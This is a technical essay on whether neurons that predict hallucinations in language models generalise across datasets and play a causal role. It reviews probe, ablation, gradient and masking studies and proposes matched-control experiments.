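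If the trees have learned cues peculiar to one dataset, their accuracy should fall on another. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues tested this in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) with random forests, linear probes and other detectors. They trained the detectors on residual-stream activations from LLaMA 2 7B, using RAGTruth, a dataset of answers, summaries and business descriptions based on supplied material.

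People marked 86% of the business descriptions as containing hallucinations, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71. The random forest scored 0.70 on all three tasks together, but 0.68 on the answers alone, 0.52 on the descriptions and 0.64 on the summaries. The description prompts contained structured data, and a linear probe could recognise that format perfectly from the activations. A high-gain feature could therefore just be detecting the format. The language model may well use that feature to read the data even if the feature causes no hallucinations.

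On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, the same forest scored 0.50, and logistic regression fell from 0.80 to 0.51. Part of the drop could come from the labels, since people annotated RAGTruth whereas another language model judged the SQuAD answers. But Dubanowska and colleagues also found poor transfer within RAGTruth, where a forest trained on question answering scored 0.49 on descriptions and 0.51 on summaries.

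Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) report similar failures with MLP neurons in *Readable but Not Controllable*. They trained linear probes at the end of the prompt to predict whether four language models would answer medical questions correctly. Their main results appear to pool four datasets with very different error rates, which for PMC-LLaMA ranged from 7% to 75%.

Their counts let us calculate the AUROC of a rule that ignores the activations and scores each question by its dataset's error rate. The table compares this rule with the probes. The last two columns are averages over the four datasets and over the twelve ways of training on one dataset and testing on another.

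| Language model | Probe, pooled data | Dataset's error rate alone | Probe, same dataset | Probe, another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

For PMC-LLaMA, knowing which dataset a question came from predicts almost as well as the probe does, and the probe is no better than guessing on a new dataset. For Llama 3.1, the probe adds much more to what the dataset alone predicts, and part of its accuracy carries over to a new dataset.

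Other detectors transfer better. In *H-Neurons*, researchers at Tsinghua University trained a sparse linear probe on trivia questions and tested it on biomedical ones. Its accuracy on the biomedical questions ranged from 66% to 76% across six language models, with equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers. On questions about invented things, however, accuracy ranged from 43% for Llama 3.1 8B to 97% for Llama 3.3 70B. *NeuroActiSep* also reports good transfer, but of a weaker kind. The researchers chose neurons on one dataset and trained a new probe on those neurons for each of the other datasets, so the weights could adapt.

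If the trees fail to transfer to new questions, that is a good reason to doubt that the high-gain neurons belong to a general recall mechanism. Successful transfer is only mild support, because a confounder such as popularity can also carry over. In the running example, a suitable test would train the trees on towers and churches, then apply them without retraining to castles, or to the question of who designed each building.

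### What happened when researchers changed predictive neurons

Only an intervention on the language model can show whether it uses a neuron. None of the studies below chose its neurons by total gain, so they are evidence about whether predictive neurons in general have causal effects, but they do not test the total-gain ranking.

The most positive result comes from *H-Neurons*. The researchers took 1,000 questions that a language model answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron they measured the size of its contribution relative to the output of the whole MLP block:

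contribution of neuron j = |a_j| × length of w_j / length of the block's output

Here a_j is the neuron's activation and w_j is its row of W_out. They averaged this over the tokens of the answer and trained a logistic regression that set most weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights, which contribute more when the answer is wrong, "H-neurons". In Mistral 7B, the regression kept 0.35 neurons per thousand, or about 160, and classified 78% of cases correctly on trivia questions, compared with 62% for the same number of random neurons.

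They then multiplied the activations of these neurons by a factor between 0, which suppresses them completely, and 3. Four benchmarks measured whether the language model accepted false premises, adopted false information from the prompt, gave up correct answers when challenged, or followed harmful instructions. These behaviours generally became more common as the factor rose. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones, or about 9 and 7 points over the full range. The increase was not always steady, and in the smallest model the tendency to give up correct answers first rose and then fell.

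The researchers interpret this as evidence that the neurons control "over-compliance", of which hallucination is one form. They compared the neurons with random ones for detection but report no such comparison for the intervention, so one can't tell how much compliance would have changed if they had tripled 160 other neurons in the same layers. They also didn't choose the neurons on predictive power alone, because they set the strength of the sparsity penalty partly by how well the language model answered trivia questions after they had suppressed the candidates. The benchmarks measure compliance, which is a different behaviour from naming the wrong city for a landmark.

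Vankadaru and colleagues did include random neurons, and their result was close to null. They steered each language model at the layer where hallucinations were easiest to detect and tested it on the held-out 20% of questions. On their measure of how much the output changed, the selected neurons scored 0.012 and the random ones 0.008. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger steering had no clear effect on correctness, and after correcting for multiple tests they found no significant advantage in any of 16 combinations of language model and dataset. Several combinations had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers in the test set, too few to detect a modest effect.

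Their title suggests a stronger conclusion than their method of selecting neurons supports. For detection, they ranked neurons by how well each one separated correct from hallucinated answers. For steering, they used the neurons that contributed most to the block's output, which may not be the most predictive ones. They also steered along the difference between the average activations for correct and hallucinated answers, which does depend on the labels, and again found no reliable control.

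The two studies are compatible, because one changed neurons throughout the language model and measured compliance, while the other changed a single layer and measured medical accuracy. Vankadaru and colleagues also give a reason to expect changing a short list of neurons to have weak effects. In their data, 500 random neurons predicted hallucination about as well as the best probe (AUROC 0.807 against 0.808 in BioMistral). *NeuroActiSep* found the same with free-form questions, where several thousand random neurons in Mistral reached 0.829 and the selected ones 0.825. If so many neurons carry the information, a neuron's place among the most predictive is weak evidence that it has a special role.

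### Partial causes

A feature can also have a real but limited effect. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied the smallest GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right next word is "Mary". For each of 16 names, a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream had at least one unit that was highly active when that name was the right answer and barely active when it was the wrong one.

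Removing a unit's contribution lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by an average of 0.67, from about 3.7, when the unit's name was the right answer. It had almost no effect on other prompts. With 15 units removed at once, the language model was still correct on 98% of prompts. Accuracy understates the units' importance because a loss of 0.7 from a margin of 3.7 rarely changes the answer, so logit differences are a better measure for this kind of experiment.

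The most selective units were not the most influential. The unit for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when he was the wrong one, and removing it worsened performance by 0.34. The unit for "Jane" had a ratio of 19, and removing it worsened performance by 1.16. Across ten units, the correlation between the ratio and the effect was −0.56. With so few units, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that more selective units have smaller effects, but it does show that selectivity is an unreliable guide to influence.

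When Munigety reworded the sentences, the units remained active on the right names and still identified them perfectly, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. (The 0.89 differs from the 0.67 reported earlier in the same paper.) Trees trained on either wording could have given these units the same gain, even though their influence on the language model fell by about half.

Hase and colleagues (2023) successfully edited facts outside the sites identified by causal tracing, which suggests that changing a component can produce a new answer even if the unedited language model did not rely on that component to recall the old one. If tripling a high-gain neuron's activation changes the answer, we know that the neuron can influence the answer, but not that the model was using it. Removing the neuron's normal variation is a better test of whether it was.

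### Ablating top-gain neurons against matched controls

To test whether the language model uses the neurons at the top of a total-gain ranking, an experimenter can ablate them and compare the damage with that from ablating similar neurons. The comparison is necessary because ablating any 20 neurons may do some harm. The controls could follow those in *NeuroActiSep*, which used them only to compare detectors. For each selected set, the researchers drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer. They also built a control set from neurons whose activations varied a lot but whose scores were low.

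For the landmark prompts, the test could go as follows:

1. Choose the top 20 neurons by total gain, using only the training landmarks, and write the list down before any intervention.
2. For each of them, find neurons in the same layer whose contributions have a similar average size and spread. A contribution is the activation times the length of the neuron's row in W_out. Draw 199 control sets from these neurons.
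3. Run the language model on the held-out landmarks, replacing the activations of the 20 neurons at the last subject token with their training averages. Repeat this for every control set.
4. Record how far the logit of the right city falls relative to that of a fixed wrong city.
5. Compare the average fall for the top-gain set with the 199 control values. If it is larger than all but nine of them, the chance of such a result from a matched random set is about 5%.

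Matching the spread matters because replacing an activation with its average changes a widely varying neuron more. The damage from ablation therefore depends on a neuron's scale, although total gain doesn't. Without matching, ablating the top-gain set might do more or less damage than ablating the comparison set simply because its activations vary more or less.

The top 20 neurons from an ensemble trained on shuffled labels make a good second control. The same algorithm picks them from the same table, so they reflect any bias it has toward certain kinds of neurons, but their gain is unrelated to correctness.

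Ablating a neuron by replacing its activations with their average removes only the differences between landmarks. If the neuron is equally active for every landmark, the replacement changes nothing and cannot show whether the language model uses it. Setting the activations to zero can, because it removes the neuron's entire contribution, but it may put the language model into a state that never occurred in training.

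Running both sets of ablations on prompts unrelated to landmarks is also worthwhile. If ablating the top-gain neurons lowers the scores of correct answers on those prompts too, the neurons may be important to the language model without being involved in recalling where buildings are.

The language model may still use the top-gain neurons even if ablating them has no more effect than ablating the controls. If ten neurons do the same job, the other nine may compensate when one is ablated. The experimenter can reduce this problem by ablating whole clusters of correlated neurons and by repeating the test with the top 50, 100 and 200 neurons. If only the larger top-gain sets differ from their controls, the language model probably has other neurons that do the same job.

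Activation patching can then show what the neurons contribute. Suppose the language model names the right city for the Eiffel Tower but the wrong one for Belém Tower. The experimenter copies the activations of the top-gain neurons from the first prompt into the second. If the score for "Paris" rises, the neurons carry information about the specific city. If the score for "Lisbon" rises instead, that would suggest a more general signal, perhaps one that strengthens recall of any facts the language model has stored about the subject.

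### Gradients as a first screen

Ablating all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 one at a time, on hundreds of prompts, would take a very long time. A gradient gives an approximate answer for all of them at once. Let m be the logit difference between the right and wrong cities, a_j the activation of neuron j, and ā_j its average. Then

fall in m after ablating neuron j ≈ (a_j − ā_j) × ∂m/∂a_j

The derivative is the rate at which m changes with the activation, and a single backward pass through the language model computes it for every neuron. The experimenter can average these estimates over the prompts and check whether the neurons with high total gain also have large estimated effects. Unlike total gain, the estimate comes from the language model's computation, so a neuron whose activation affects nothing later in the model gets a value of zero.

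The approximation assumes that m changes along a straight line, which fails when neurons back each other up. Suppose m depends on two neurons through

m = the smaller of 1 and a_1 + a_2

and both are fully active at 1, with 0 as the baseline. Their sum is 2, so a small change to either has no effect and both gradients are zero. Ablating either neuron alone also has no effect, though ablating both lowers m from 1 to 0.

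*Integrated gradients* deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from the baseline to the actual activations. On the first half of the path m rises with both neurons, and on the second half it stays at 1. Each neuron's average gradient is therefore 0.5, and the two values add up to the full change of 1. According to *NeuroActiSep*, *Truth Neurons* (2025) used integrated gradients to select neurons and found that intervening on them changed performance on truthfulness tests. Integrated gradients is slower because it needs a gradient at many points on the path. Both versions only estimate what an intervention would do, so they are best used to decide which neurons to ablate.

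### Trees trained on interventions

The weakness of the total-gain argument comes from the table used to train the trees, and training them on a different table can remove it. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (*ProxySPEX*, 2025) also trained boosted trees to predict a language model's output, but each row of their table records an experiment. They took one input, masked a random selection of its words, sentences or image patches, and ran the language model on the rest. The columns show which parts they kept, and the target is a number computed from the output, such as the score for a positive film review.

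Because the masking is random, the columns can't be correlated with popularity or any other confounder, so the associations the trees find are causal. If the trees find that the output is lower whenever a certain sentence is missing, then removing that sentence lowers the output, apart from errors in the trees' fit.

The method also applies to parts of the language model. Butler and colleagues masked attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B while it answered multiple-choice exam questions. They report that accounting for interactions between heads let them remove more heads than a linear method did, and that interactions within a layer mattered more in deeper layers.

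They do not rank features by total gain. After training, they convert the trees into *Fourier coefficients*, one for each combination T of features:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ over sets S of kept features (−1)^|S ∩ T| f(S)

Here n is the number of features, f(S) is the output when only the features in S are left unmasked, and |S ∩ T| is the number of features in both S and T. A coefficient for a single feature measures its effect averaged over all maskings of the others, while one for a pair measures how much one feature's effect depends on the other.

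Two neurons that back each other up show how the coefficients differ from total gain. Suppose the language model is right as long as at least one neuron is intact, so f is 0 when both are masked and 1 otherwise. The coefficients are −¼ for each neuron and −¼ for the pair. (With this sign convention, a negative coefficient for a single neuron means keeping it raises the output.) If a tree splits on the first neuron and then on the second, the first split reduces the variance by 0.0625 and the second by 0.125. Total gain would therefore still depend on the order of the splits, even though random masking has removed the confounding.

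Masking one part at a time can't find such a pair, because either neuron is enough on its own. Random masking finds it because both neurons are masked in a quarter of the rows. But with ten interchangeable neurons, all ten are masked in only one row out of 1,024, so each neuron's effect almost disappears. Correlated neurons should therefore share a single mask, just as they would share a cluster when summing gain.

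The other reason to group neurons or shorten the list is to reduce computation. Butler and colleagues used between two and eight times n log₂ n maskings for each input with n features. At the upper end, 20 clusters of high-gain neurons need about 690 runs of the language model per prompt, while the 6,400 neurons of one GPT-2 layer need about 650,000. Masking half of a layer at once could also disrupt the language model so badly that the experimenter learns little about its normal behaviour. With a short list of clusters from a total-gain ranking, the experimenter can replace the masked activations with their averages and leave the rest of the layer untouched.
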